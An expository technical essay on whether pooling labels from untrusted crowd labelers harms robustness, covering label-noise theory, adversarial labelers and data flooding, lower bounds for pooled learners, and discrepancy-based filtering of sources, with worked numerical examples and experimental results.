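# Labeler-aware and labeler-agnostic learning: does pooling labels from untrusted sources hurt robustness?

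## What is kept and what is lost when labels are merged

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples paired with answers, such as a photograph with the word "cat" attached or a product review marked as positive. The answer is called the label, and the person, organisation or other model that supplies it is the labeler. Large training sets need more labels than any one labeler can give, so their builders hire crowds through online platforms, contract with labelling firms or ask volunteers. Most labelers try to answer correctly, but some click at random to earn the fee, and a few may give wrong answers on purpose.

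Whoever assembles the dataset can pool the labels, merging them all into one training set and dropping the record of who gave which. Training on such a set is labeler-agnostic learning. Labeler-aware learning keeps the record and uses it, for instance to give some labelers less weight or to leave them out. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) draws the contrast in these terms. Much of what people do in practice falls somewhere between the two.

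### The same eight labels, with and without names

*Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, by Zheng, Li and colleagues, compares 17 methods for getting correct answers from a crowd. In a small example from the paper, three labelers decide whether two shop listings describe the same product. Here are eight of their labels, on three pairs of listings.

| Labeler | Pair of listings | Same product? |
|---|---|---|
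| A | iPad Two / iPad 2nd generation | no |
| A | iPad Two / iPhone 4 | yes |
| A | iPhone 4 / iPhone 4th generation | no |
| B | iPad Two / iPhone 4 | no |
| B | iPhone 4 / iPhone 4th generation | no |
| C | iPad Two / iPad 2nd generation | yes |
| C | iPad Two / iPhone 4 | no |
| C | iPhone 4 / iPhone 4th generation | yes |

The correct answers are yes for the two iPads, no for the iPad and the iPhone, and yes for the two iPhones. So A is wrong all three times, B is wrong once out of two, and C is never wrong. Pooling removes the first column.

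| Pair of listings | Same product? |
|---|---|
| iPad Two / iPad 2nd generation | no |
| iPad Two / iPad 2nd generation | yes |
| iPad Two / iPhone 4 | yes |
| iPad Two / iPhone 4 | no |
| iPad Two / iPhone 4 | no |
| iPhone 4 / iPhone 4th generation | no |
| iPhone 4 / iPhone 4th generation | no |
| iPhone 4 / iPhone 4th generation | yes |

Four of the eight rows are still wrong, but the second table no longer shows that three of those errors came from A. Eight unrelated labelers giving one label each could have produced the same rows. The second table also omits how many labels each labeler gave. This hardly matters here, where A and C gave three each and B gave two, but in a real project one labeler may supply most of the set.

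Merging also loses the fact that A contradicts C on every pair. A reader of the first table can see this without knowing any correct answers, and can conclude that A and C are not both reliable. Zheng and colleagues use such clues in the full example, which has 17 labels on six pairs. Leaving aside one tied pair, C agrees with the majority four times out of five, and A and B three times each. A method that starts from these differences and refines them gets all six pairs right, whereas a majority vote ties on the iPads and gets the iPhones wrong. Even a labeler as bad as A is in these rows can be useful, because on a yes-or-no question someone who is always wrong is as informative as someone who is always right, provided that the learner knows whose answers to reverse.

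Disagreeing with other labelers can suggest bad faith but doesn't prove it. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) measured how well individual labelers agreed with the majority label, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 labelers scored below 0.3. In a sentiment dataset, White labelers averaged 0.42 and Black labelers 0.37. Nobody was attacking these datasets; people read the same text differently when the question is subjective. A learner that treats every dissenter as malicious will therefore discard labels from honest minorities.

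### Who decides what to keep

The person who trains a model often can't choose whether to merge the labels, because whoever published the data has already merged them. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of release. The most common is a single merged label per item. Some datasets instead give the distribution of labels, say 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic", which preserves the disagreement but not who gave each label. Others publish every individual label under an anonymous identifier, and a few add background information about the labelers. Labeler-aware learning becomes possible at the third level, because it only needs an identifier for each labeler that stays the same across items.

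CIFAR and ImageNet, two image collections used in much of computer vision, are at the first level. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, point out that both provide one label per image, although each label came from several pieces of human feedback. Published descriptions of datasets often omit the missing details too. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, examined 200 papers on applied machine learning, from medicine to the humanities. Forty-five appeared to have collected their own human labels, and of those, 29 did not give the number of labelers and 31 did not give the number per item. Dawson and Polikar ask dataset builders to keep the record of who labelled what. That seems easy to do, and users who don't need the record can discard it, but they can't restore it if it is missing.

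### Training as an average

Most of the arguments about pooling concern one way of training, empirical risk minimisation. It starts from a loss function ℓ, which assigns a number to each prediction, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong one and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model h is its expected loss on new cases, with input x and correct label y:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]

Nobody can compute this, because it refers to cases that have not arrived yet. Training therefore substitutes the average loss over the n labels at hand, the empirical risk:

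R̂(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The learner picks the model with the lowest average from a fixed class of candidates. Its excess risk is the true risk of that model minus the true risk of the best model in the class.

Pooling has a consequence that is easy to miss in this formula. Suppose that labeler j supplied nⱼ of the n labels, and write R̂ⱼ(h) for the average loss on those labels alone. The pooled average then splits exactly:

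R̂(h) = Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) R̂ⱼ(h)

Each labeler's weight in training equals their share of the labels. If nine labelers give 1,000 labels each and a tenth gives 9,000, the tenth has half the weight. An attacker can gain weight this way by submitting many labels, which Dawson and Polikar call data flooding.

### Careless errors and adversarial labels

An adversarial label is a wrong label that someone gives on purpose to damage the trained model. The average above does not account for motive, so the effect of wrong labels on training depends on where they occur in the data, whether they are deliberate or careless.

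Take yes-or-no labels that are wrong at random, independently of everything else, at a rate e. A model disagrees with such a label either when the model is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, so its expected measured error is

(1 − e)R(h) + e(1 − R(h)) = e + (1 − 2e)R(h)

As long as the label error rate e is below one half, a model with lower true error also has lower measured error. With 20% of labels wrong, a model with a true error of 5% has a measured error of 23%, and one with a true error of 10% has a measured error of 26%. Pooling therefore preserves the models' ranking, but the gap between them shrinks from five percentage points to three, so the learner needs more data to detect it.

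An attacker can do far more damage than in the harmless case, with half the overall error rate, by concentrating the wrong labels on one kind of item. If 10% of all labels are wrong and all of them fall on a kind that makes up 15% of the set, two thirds of the labels on that kind are wrong. A flexible enough model then gets the lowest average loss by learning the wrong answer for those items.

Dawson and Polikar's simulated attackers work out the most likely answer and then submit the second most likely one, so the wrong labels fall where classes are easiest to confuse. An attacker who misjudges the item may give the right label by accident. Careless labelers make mistakes on hard items, and several may make the same mistake, so Dawson and Polikar let the errors of their good-faith labelers depend on the item as well. The random case is best read as the most favorable one for pooling. In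 *FLEA*, a study of learning from several datasets of doubtful quality, Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) remark that deliberate manipulation is typically harder to detect and correct for than accidental bias.

### Four practices on the range

At the labeler-agnostic end, the learner trains on every label in one pool. If an item has several labels, each enters the average as a separate row. *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) calls this label separation, though the method does not distinguish between labelers. In the paper's model, all the labels on an item come from the same noisy process, so knowing who gave each label would add no information.

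Majority vote is the simplest form of aggregation, which reduces several labels on one item to a single label. It depends on redundancy, which means having several labelers label the same item. The learner then minimises the average loss over the voted labels. If three labelers err independently with probability e, the vote is wrong with probability e³ + 3e²(1 − e). This is about 10% for e = 0.2, about 35% for e = 0.4 and about 65% for e = 0.6, so voting increases the error rate when each labeler is wrong more than half the time. If two of the three labelers are attackers who agree on a wrong answer, the vote is always wrong.

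Voting groups labels by item and ignores reliability, the probability that a labeler gives the correct label. It assumes that all labelers are equally reliable and err at random, as Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) point out in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*. In their survey of text datasets, 34% of the publications that had labels to reconcile used majority vote, only 1% used a probabilistic method, and 46% did not clearly report their method. Voting also requires some check on identity, to make sure that the three votes on an item come from three labelers and not from one labeler with three accounts.

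Collecting three labels per item means labeling a third as many items on the same budget, so many projects collect only one. Voting is then impossible, but the labelers' identities are still informative, because each labeler's answers can be compared with the general pattern in the data even when no two labelers have labeled the same item.

The third practice is to cap the number of labels from any one labeler or to give each labeler equal weight. With J labelers, equal weighting changes labeler j's share of the training average from nⱼ/n to 1/J. In the earlier example, the labeler with 9,000 labels drops from half the weight to a tenth. The practice requires labeler identifiers but no judgment about who is good, and it removes most of the effect of flooding. It does nothing against a large number of hostile labelers who each contribute a normal amount. It also has a drawback when nobody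 is attacking, because under equal weighting a diligent labeler's 9,000 good labels count for no more than a beginner's 50 noisy ones.

A labeler-aware learner estimates each labeler's reliability and weights or filters their labels accordingly. The simplest estimate is a single number, and a fuller one is a confusion matrix, a table of answer probabilities for each true class, which the Dawid-Skene model made standard in this field. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a labeler who answers "yes" with probability 0.8 when the truth is yes, and "no" with probability 0.7 when the truth is no. The matrix can show that a labeler leans towards one answer, which a single number would hide. To estimate reliability, the project can plant test items with known answers, compare labelers with each other, or compare them with a model's predictions. Each method needs data, and a labeler who has given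 five labels provides very little.

### The question, stated precisely

Comparing the two ends of the range requires a definition of the attacker. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) defines one for sources that each contribute a whole dataset, inputs as well as labels. The attacker knows the learning algorithm, controls a share α of the sources, and can replace their data with anything. The set of corrupted sources is fixed in advance in the weaker version, while in the stronger one the attacker chooses it after inspecting all the data. A learner is robust if, whatever the attacker does, its excess risk falls below any chosen level with high probability once each source supplies enough data. An attacker who can only change labels has less power, and one who can only flip them at random has less still.

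α is the share of hostile contributors, not of hostile labels. If one labeler in ten is hostile and holds half the labels, as above, then half of a pooled learner's training set is hostile even though α is only 0.1. The question is for which attackers, and at what α, a pooled learner ends with higher excess risk than a learner that keeps identities.

When α is zero and the sources resemble each other, Iofinova and colleagues see no drawback in merging everything. When α reaches one half, no method can succeed in general, because attackers can supply false but consistent data from as many contributors as supply true data, and there is no way to tell from the data which is true. Most guarantees in this field therefore assume an honest majority, meaning that the attacker controls fewer than half of the labelers or sources.

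## The proof that a pooled learner can be defeated, and what it assumes

An attacker who controls whole sources can keep a pooled learner's error above a fixed level, however much data the learner receives. Konstantinov and colleagues prove this in the same paper that defined the attacker above. Working through their short proof with numbers shows which of the attacker's powers causes this error. Without that power, and under a few further conditions, pooling can succeed.

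### The claim

Suppose that N sources supply m examples each and that the attacker controls a share α of the sources. The learner merges all the examples and runs any algorithm it likes on the merged set, including one designed to resist noise, with no limit on computing time. For every such learner there is a data distribution and an attacker for which

P(error > α / (8(1 − α))) > 1/20

Neither m nor N appears in the bound, so no pooled learner is robust in the sense defined earlier.

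The theorem's only requirement of the model class is that it contain two models that agree on one input and disagree on another, which is true of practically any class in use. One of the two models is exactly right, so the best achievable error is zero and all of the learner's error is excess risk. The attacker is the weaker of the two kinds described earlier, so the bound also holds against the stronger kind.

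The theorem guarantees that each pooled learner has at least one bad case, which the proof constructs. It does not imply that pooling fails on every dataset.

### Ten sources, two of them hostile

Suppose there are ten sources with 1,000 examples each, and two of the sources are hostile, so α = 0.2. The data contain only two distinct inputs, a common one and a rare one. The common input's label is known, but the learner must infer from the data whether the rare input's true label is yes or no. The proof gives the rare input a probability of α/(2(1 − α)), which is 1/8 here.

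The eight honest sources hold 8,000 examples in total, so about 1,000 are copies of the rare input with the correct label. The attackers control 2,000 examples. They count the honest copies of the rare input, submit the same number with the opposite label, and use their remaining examples for correctly labelled copies of the common input.

| | Rare input, true label | Rare input, opposite label | Common input |
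|---|---|---|---|
| Eight honest sources | 1,000 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Two attackers | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Merged set | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |

Suppose the rare input's true label were the other one. The honest sources and the attackers would swap answers, and the merged set would contain exactly the same examples. A learner that sees only the merged set must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and in one of them it is wrong on an eighth of all inputs.

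The learner may well detect the corruption, because honest data would never show the same input with two different labels, but detecting it doesn't help here. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, analyse learners that remove both examples from each contradictory pair. Such a learner would have no copies of the rare input left.

The attackers don't need to see the honest data if they know how often the rare input occurs. They can draw their number of copies at random from the distribution that the honest number follows. The two counts will then differ slightly, but each label is equally likely to have the higher count.

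The theorem's bound for α = 0.2 is 1/32, a quarter of the error of 1/8 in this example. The bound is lower because the proof works with averages. It uses only the fact that the learner's errors in the two cases add up to 1/8, so the average error is at least 1/16 in one of them. An error that averages at least 1/16 and never exceeds 1/8 must be at least 1/32 with probability at least 1/3. The attackers also need enough space to match the honest copies, and for very small datasets the proof can only guarantee this with probability 3/20. Multiplying 1/3 by 3/20 gives the theorem's probability of 1/20.

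With 8,000 honest examples, the number of honest copies has a standard deviation of about 30, so the attackers almost never run out of space. Collecting more data makes the attack more reliable. In the less favorable case, a learner under the attack that commits to one label for the rare input has an error of 1/8 at least half the time.

A learner that keeps the sources apart can identify the honest label for the rare input if it can rely on an honest majority. Each of the eight honest sources has about 125 copies of that input, and all eight give it the same label, while at most two sources give it the opposite one. Konstantinov and colleagues build a general filter on comparisons of this kind. They also stress that the attacker is no weaker here than in the pooled case. The only difference is that the learner knows which examples came from the same source.

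### The older limits for a single dataset

Merging the ten sources produces one dataset in which a fifth of the examples are bad, a problem theorists had studied long before. In Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), an attacker controls each example independently with probability η and can replace it with anything. The paper shows that a learner can guarantee an error of ε only if η is below ε/(1 + ε). The learner therefore cannot guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), which is 25% for η = 0.2. The paper's rule of thumb is that 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% bad examples.

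The proof uses the same device, two possible truths that produce identical data. The attackers in the ten-source example can reach the older limit. If the rare input has a probability just under 1/4 instead of 1/8, the honest sources hold almost 2,000 copies of it, and the attackers can still match them. The 8 in the theorem's denominator allows a simple proof that covers every sample size, but the real worst case for pooling is about eight times the stated bound.

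Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, consider a stronger attacker who sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace. The limit rises to 2η, or 40% in the example. This attacker can relabel correct copies, so each change removes a correct label and adds a false one. If an input has 4,000 copies among 10,000 examples, relabelling 2,000 of them splits its labels evenly.

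Both limits apply to learners that give one fixed answer per input. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, works out what a learner can achieve if it may answer at random with chosen probabilities. On the rare input above, tossing a coin gives an error of 1/16 whichever label is true, whereas a fixed answer gives either 0 or 1/8. The table compares the lowest error a learner can guarantee in each setting as the amount of data grows.

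| Attacker's power over a share η of the examples | Fixed answers | Random answers | With η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces examples that fall to the attacker by chance | η/(1 − η) | half of η/(1 − η) | 25% and 12.5% |
| Picks the examples and replaces them | 2η | 3η/2 | 40% and 30% |
| Picks the examples but changes only labels | 2η | η | 40% and 20% |

Blanc also observes that the limits for fixed answers depend on a single input that recurs many times in the data. If no input carries much weight, a learner with fixed answers can do as well as one with random answers. This would apply to a collection of photographs in which no two are the same. A learner that has a trustworthy sample of unlabeled inputs can reduce the 3η/2 to η. Even with these improvements, the floor stays proportional to η.

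When the model class contains the true rule, plain empirical risk minimisation reaches the lower limits on error for fixed answers, so an attacker cannot push its error much above them. With 1% of the examples corrupted, the worst case is an error of about 1% or 2%, depending on the attacker. Someone who expects few attackers and can accept that error may reasonably pool the labels. The theorem is a serious warning for a project that needs an error of one in ten thousand, or that has to trust a fifth of its sources blindly.

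### When the attacker can change only the labels

In the ten-source example, half of the attackers' submissions were copies of the rare input, which makes up only an eighth of the data. A source can do this because it supplies its own inputs, but a labeler usually can't because the project assigns the items.

Suppose that the project draws 10,000 items itself and randomly assigns 1,000 to each of ten labelers. Two of the labelers are hostile, and the other eight make no mistakes. The hostile labelers now receive about 250 copies of the rare input, and even if they mislabel every one, correct labels for that input outnumber wrong ones by about 1,000 to 250. Each item has a 20% chance of going to a hostile labeler, so the expected share of wrong labels is at most 20% on every kind of item.

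This protection holds well beyond the two-input example. Let f be the rule that gives every item its correct label, yes or no, and let η(x) be the probability that the label on item x is wrong. Applying the earlier formula for random errors to each item, with η(x) in place of e, and averaging over all items gives the expected error of a model h as measured on the noisy labels:

R̃(h) = E[η(x)] + E[(1 − 2η(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ f(x)}]

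The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the same for every model. If η(x) is below one half everywhere, f has the lowest noisy error, because the second term is zero for f and positive for any model that is wrong on more than a negligible share of items. If the model class contains f and is not too complex for the amount of data, empirical risk minimisation on the pooled labels approaches f as the data grow. This method doesn't require η(x) or the attackers' identities.

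Angluin and Laird introduced the case of a constant η(x) in 1988, and Kearns and Li contrast it with their own malicious errors, since learners can cope with random label errors at any rate short of one half. Here the attackers may choose where to lie, as long as the flip rate stays below one half on every item. When some fixed level η_max below one half caps the flip rate, theorists speak of Massart noise, after the statistician Pascal Massart. The formula then gives a direct guarantee:

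R(h) ≤ (R̃(h) − R̃(f)) / (1 − 2η_max)

With η_max = 0.2, a model whose noisy error is within three percentage points of the minimum has a true error of at most 5%.

Honest mistakes bring the flip rate closer to one half. If honest labelers get item x wrong with probability e(x), the flip rate can be as high as α + (1 − α)e(x). With α = 0.2, this maximum is below one half only if e(x) is below 37.5%. Pooling is therefore most vulnerable on items that honest labelers find hard, even when attackers cannot choose which items they label.

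Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, ask whether any other method could beat plain training on such labels. For each item, they measure how much of the correct answer's lead over its rivals remains after the noise. In the yes-or-no case above, this measure is 1 − 2η(x). If it exceeds some level κ on all but a share ε of the items, the excess risk of plain training is at most ε plus a term proportional to 1/(κ√n), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of labels. No method that uses only the items and their noisy labels can do much better in the worst case. If κ is halved, keeping the second term the same size takes roughly four times as many labels.

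They also tried the idea on CIFAR-N, an image dataset that includes real labelers' mistakes. They trained a linear classifier on features from a network that had learned without labels, ignoring the noise, and got the best results on that benchmark at the time. For two classes, *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) likewise concludes that plain training attains the best possible bound in terms of the noise level.

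These results are encouraging for pooling, but they don't compare it with labeler-aware learning, because all the methods compared receive the same pooled labels. A method that also knows who gave each label has more information, and the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues doesn't apply to it.

### Where the label-only guarantee breaks

Random assignment matters more than the restriction to labels. If the two attackers can choose their own items, they can put all 2,000 of their labels on a kind of item that makes up 4,000 of the 10,000. Half the labels on that kind are then wrong, and no learner can determine from the pool which half. The last row of the table of limits shows this case, in which fixed answers can be wrong on 40% of items even though the attacker never changes an input.

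Submitting more labels has the same effect, even if the project assigns items at random, because the flip rate is capped by the attackers' share of the labels rather than by α, their share of the labelers. The attackers hold half of all labels once each submits (1 − α)/α times as many as an honest labeler, which is only four times as many for α = 0.2. The guarantee therefore no longer holds if labelers can work as much as they like, unless the project caps or reweights their contributions.

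The derivation also assumed that every item has one correct answer. On a subjective question, honest labelers might favor yes by 55% to 45%. If a fifth of the labels (α = 0.2) come from attackers who all answer no, the share of yes falls to 44% and the pooled majority flips. At that α, attackers can reverse the majority on any item where fewer than 62.5% of honest labelers agree. In the terms of Zhu and colleagues, the correct answer has no lead left on those items, and more data of the same kind won't restore it.

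Another weak point is the assumption that some model in the class is exactly right. Suppose the learner can only choose between two models. The first is wrong on a group of items that makes up 10% of the data, and the second is wrong on a separate group that makes up 15%, so the first is better. If the attackers, who hold a fifth of the labels, lie only about the second group, the factor 1 − 2η(x) falls to 0.6 there. The second model's mistakes then count for 15 × 0.6 = 9 points, against 10 for the first. The pooled learner picks the worse model and loses five points of accuracy, although only 3% of all labels are wrong.

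In such cases, under Massart noise and with enough data, the chosen model's error is at most 1/(1 − 2η_max) times that of the best model in the class. For example, if η_max = 0.2 and the best model's error is 10%, the chosen model's error is at most 16.7%. When the best model is nearly perfect, an attacker can do little damage. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem in their upper bound by assuming that the class contains the best classifier for the noisy labels.

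Finally, the argument counts mistakes, and practical training rarely does. Searching for the model with the fewest disagreements usually takes too long, as Blanc and colleagues note, so people minimise a smoother surrogate loss instead. For a general loss ℓ, the expected noisy loss on item x is

(1 − 2η(x)) · ℓ(h(x), f(x)) + η(x) · [ℓ(h(x), yes) + ℓ(h(x), no)]

When the loss counts mistakes, the bracket always equals 1, because any answer is wrong for exactly one of the two labels. For most surrogate losses, it changes with the model's prediction, so noise can change which model is chosen. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) therefore proves its guarantee only for losses whose noisy risk is a reweighted version of the clean risk.

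A small example shows the failure. Items sit at positions 0, 1 and 2, in equal numbers. Their correct labels are no, yes and yes, which the learner codes as −1, 1 and 1. It fits a straight line by least squares and answers yes wherever the fitted value is above zero. On clean labels the fitted values are −0.67, 0.33 and 1.33, so all three answers are right. If attackers supply 30% of the labels at each position and always answer no, the average labels become −1, 0.4 and 0.4, and the fitted values become −0.77, −0.07 and 0.63. The learner now misclassifies the items at position 1, a third of the total, although no flip rate exceeds 30% and the model class contains a line that classifies every item correctly. A learner that minimized the number of mistakes on the noisy labels would still have preferred the correct rule, which disagrees with 20% of them, to the least-squares rule, which disagrees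 with 33%.

A model flexible enough to fit each position separately would have avoided this failure, because its predictions would settle at the average labels, −1, 0.4 and 0.4, which all have the right sign.

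## What source identity makes possible

A learner that knows which examples came from the same source can compare the sources with one another. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that such comparisons are enough to learn robustly, even against attackers who can defeat any learner that pools the data. As long as the attackers control fewer than half of the sources, excess risk falls towards zero as each source supplies more data, whatever the attackers submit.

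### Comparing the sources in pairs

The method uses a measure called discrepancy. For two sources i and j, write R̂ᵢ(h) and R̂ⱼ(h) for the error of model h as measured on each. Their discrepancy is the largest gap that any model in the class shows between them:

d(i, j) = maxₕ |R̂ᵢ(h) − R̂ⱼ(h)|

If the discrepancy is small, every candidate model gets nearly the same score on both sources, so it hardly matters which one the learner trains on.

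The learner measures the discrepancy between every pair of sources. It marks a source as trusted if the source's discrepancy from at least half of the other sources is below a threshold. It then pools the data from the trusted sources and runs ordinary empirical risk minimisation on the result.

In the earlier example with ten sources, half of each attacker's 1,000 examples carry the wrong label. The correct model therefore has an error rate of 50% on an attacker's data and zero on an honest source's, so the discrepancy between the two sources is 50 percentage points. Two honest sources differ only by chance, usually by a point or two. If the threshold is 10 points, every honest source is within it of the other seven honest sources, while each attacker is within it only of the other attacker, so the filter drops both attackers.

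Attackers who know the threshold can stay below it, but then they can't do much harm. To stay within 10 points of the honest sources, an attacker can mislabel at most about 100 of its 1,000 examples. The two attackers together can then supply at most about 200 wrong labels for the rare input, against about 1,000 correct ones.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let s(n) be the most by which the error measured on n honest examples can differ from the true error, for any model in the class, except with some small probability. Two honest sources of m examples each then have a discrepancy of at most 2s(m), which is the threshold in the proof. A hostile source that passes must be close to at least half of the others, and fewer than half of those are hostile, so it is close to at least one honest source. Any model's error on the hostile source is therefore within 2s(m) of its error on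 an honest source, which in turn is within s(m) of the truth. Hostile sources make up at most a share α of the trusted data, so they can distort the average by at most 3α·s(m). The k honest sources, with km examples between them, add at most s(km). Because the learner might overrate the model it picks and underrate the best one, both amounts count twice:

excess risk ≤ 2s(km) + 6α·s(m)

The guarantee holds for any model class in which s(n) shrinks to zero as n grows, a property called uniform convergence. Linear classifiers with a fixed number of input features have this property.

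### What the guarantee is worth

For many common classes s(n) shrinks like 1/√n, so the excess risk is of the order

1/√(km) + α/√m

With ten sources, eight of them honest, and 1,000 examples from each, this comes to about 0.018, ignoring constants and logarithms. One honest source alone would give 0.032, and ten honest sources would give 0.010. A hospital with 1,000 records of its own could therefore gain from sharing data with nine others, even if two of them are hostile and it doesn't know which. The learner doesn't need to know α either. If nobody is attacking, it learns at the same rate as a learner that pools clean data.

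Small groups of sources gain less. With three sources, one of them hostile, the same formula gives a value 4% higher than with one honest source.

The constants also matter, and Konstantinov and colleagues prove a version of the bound that makes them explicit. At 95% confidence, and leaving out the terms for the complexity of the model class, it gives about 0.31 for the ten sources with two attackers, while the matching bound for one honest source is about 0.26. More data from each source won't reverse that order, because both bounds shrink like 1/√m. With only one attacker among the ten, the bound falls to about 0.20. These are worst-case bounds, and actual errors may be much lower. But at this scale, the proof guarantees a gain from cooperation only when the hostile share is small.

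Against the stronger attacker, who inspects all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt, the second term becomes α^(1/4)/√m. The rate for the ten sources is then about 0.032, no better than for one honest source. Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that the fourth root comes from their method of proof and not from any real advantage the attacker has.

### Why more sources are not enough

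In the rate above, adding sources shrinks only the first term. The same paper proves that some such limit is unavoidable. For every learner, including one that keeps the sources apart, there is a data distribution and an attacker for which

P(error > α / (8m)) > 1/20

This bound does not depend on the number of sources. With α = 0.2 and 1,000 examples per source, the limit is one error in 40,000, which is too small to matter for most projects. With ten examples per source, it is one in 400.

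A variation on the earlier attack explains this. Suppose there are 1,000 sources, 800 of them honest, and most honest sources never see the rare input. If the input has a probability of 1/4,000 and each source supplies 1,000 examples, roughly a quarter of the honest sources, or about 200, have a copy. The 200 attackers imitate those sources exactly, except that they reverse the label. About 200 sources then support each label and no others include the input, so the learner no longer has an honest majority for it. Ten times as many sources would make both groups ten times as large.

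A gap remains between this lower limit, which is proportional to α/m, and the guarantee, whose second term is proportional to α/√m. Both favor collecting more examples from each of fewer sources. For 100,000 examples with a fifth of the sources hostile, the guarantee's rate is about 0.006 with ten sources of 10,000 examples each, and about 0.067 with 10,000 sources of ten examples each.

This matters for labelers, who often supply only a few labels each. If a project assigns items at random, each labeler is a source with honest inputs and possibly dishonest labels, so the guarantee covers labelers too. But ten labels provide very little information about a labeler. If labelers choose their own items, the data may differ even among honest labelers, and the guarantee no longer applies.

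### The same effect in estimating frequencies

Theorists had found a similar pattern in a simpler problem, estimating how often each outcome occurs. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of phones that learn which words people usually type after a given phrase. Each user supplies a batch of k samples, and a fraction ε of the users may send anything. Here k is the batch size, not the number of honest sources. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities, and is at most 2.

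Without the batches, an error of ε is unavoidable. Jain and Orlitsky (2019) show this in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* with another pair of possible true distributions that attackers can make indistinguishable. The two are 2ε apart, so any estimate is at least ε away from one of them.

With the batches, the lowest achievable error is on the order of ε/√k. For ε = 0.1 and k = 100, that is 0.01 instead of 0.1.

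The square root comes from the natural spread of honest batches. Suppose people choose a certain word half the time. In honest batches of 100, the word's share has a standard deviation of five percentage points, so a batch with 60% is not unusual. If a tenth of all batches are hostile and each has a share of 60%, they raise the overall average from 50% to 51%. Hostile batches with a share of 100% would raise it to 55% but would be easy to spot. Larger honest batches vary less, so attackers must stay closer to the honest average to avoid detection.

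Adding more users can't remove this error. Qiao and Valiant prove that even with infinitely many batches, no method can guarantee an error below ε/√(2k), or about 0.007 in the example. They also give an algorithm with error on the order of ε/√k, but they prove this bound only for ε below 1/900, and the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of possible words.

Jain and Orlitsky found a much faster algorithm and proved an error bound that holds when up to 40% of the batches are hostile, though the bound has an extra factor of √log(1/ε). For any set of words, the algorithm compares the set's frequency in each batch with the median over all batches. When the frequencies vary more than chance would explain, it removes batches at random, with those far from the median more likely to be removed. Because the proof has a large constant, it guarantees only an error of about 1.5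 out of a possible 2 for ε = 0.1 and batches of 100 samples. Lowering the guaranteed error to 0.1 would require about 23,000 samples per batch.

The algorithm did far better in simulations than this constant suggests. When 40% of the batches were hostile and each batch had 1,000 samples, its error was close to that of an oracle estimator that excluded the hostile batches, while the pooled estimate's error was orders of magnitude larger. Jain and Orlitsky also varied how far the hostile batches were from the true distribution. Batches at an intermediate distance did the most damage, because distant ones were easy to detect and very close ones did little harm.

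*A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) extends the approach to continuous data and to yes-or-no classification. The general method is not always computationally feasible, but the paper gives an efficient version for classifiers whose "yes" region is a limited number of intervals on a line.

### Computing the discrepancy

The filter for classification requires the largest gap over all models in the class, and finding it exactly is generally infeasible. For linear classifiers, as Iofinova and colleagues point out, it is at least as hard as finding the best plane to separate two overlapping sets of points, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. In practice, researchers reverse all the labels of one source, merge it with the other and train a classifier on the result. With sources of equal size, the classifier's error on the merged set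 is half of

R̂ᵢ(h) + 1 − R̂ⱼ(h)

A low value means that the model does well on source i and badly on source j, so minimising it amounts to searching for a model with a large gap between the two. An approximate search can't overestimate the discrepancy, because any gap it finds is real, but it may underestimate it by missing the model with the largest gap. The filter may then accept a source that an exact search would have led it to reject.

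Another problem is that the measured discrepancy can't identify hostile sources when the model is very flexible. A neural network large enough to memorise its training data can learn one source's labels and the reverse of the other's, so the discrepancy is close to 100 points for any two sources, honest or not. One way round this is to compare sources with a simpler model. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, used an existing neural network to turn each image into 100 numbers and trained only linear classifiers on those.

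Even where the discrepancy is easy to approximate, the threshold from the proof can be too high to catch a serious attack. With ten sources of 1,000 examples each and 95% confidence, the filter rejects a source only if it differs from most others by about 35 percentage points, and including the complexity terms omitted here would raise that threshold. If an attacker reverses every label and a reasonable model is wrong on a third of honest examples, the model is wrong on two thirds of the attacker's examples. That gap is 33 points, which is below the threshold.

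Iofinova and colleagues tested this filter against their own method, FLEA, which replaces the fixed threshold with a ranking. For each source, FLEA measures the distance to every other source and takes roughly the median. It then keeps the sources with the lowest values, just over half of the total. FLEA was designed for classifiers that should be accurate and also treat two groups of people equally, so its distance adds two terms to the discrepancy. One is the largest difference in any model's measured fairness between the two sources, and the other is the difference between the sources in the groups' shares of the data.

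In one set of experiments, they split each of four public datasets into five sources and corrupted two of them. They tried eleven scenarios, such as reversing labels, overwriting people's recorded gender and leaving the data alone, and repeated each ten times. The table gives each method's accuracy in its worst scenario. The last column gives the accuracy of a learner that was told which sources were honest.

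| Dataset | Pooled | Filter with fixed threshold | FLEA | Honest sources only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 66.2% | 69.3% | 70.2% | 70.3% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 63.1% | 63.1% | 65.9% | 66.2% |
| Drugs | 60.0% | 60.0% | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| German credit | 58.0% | 58.0% | 65.9% | 67.3% |

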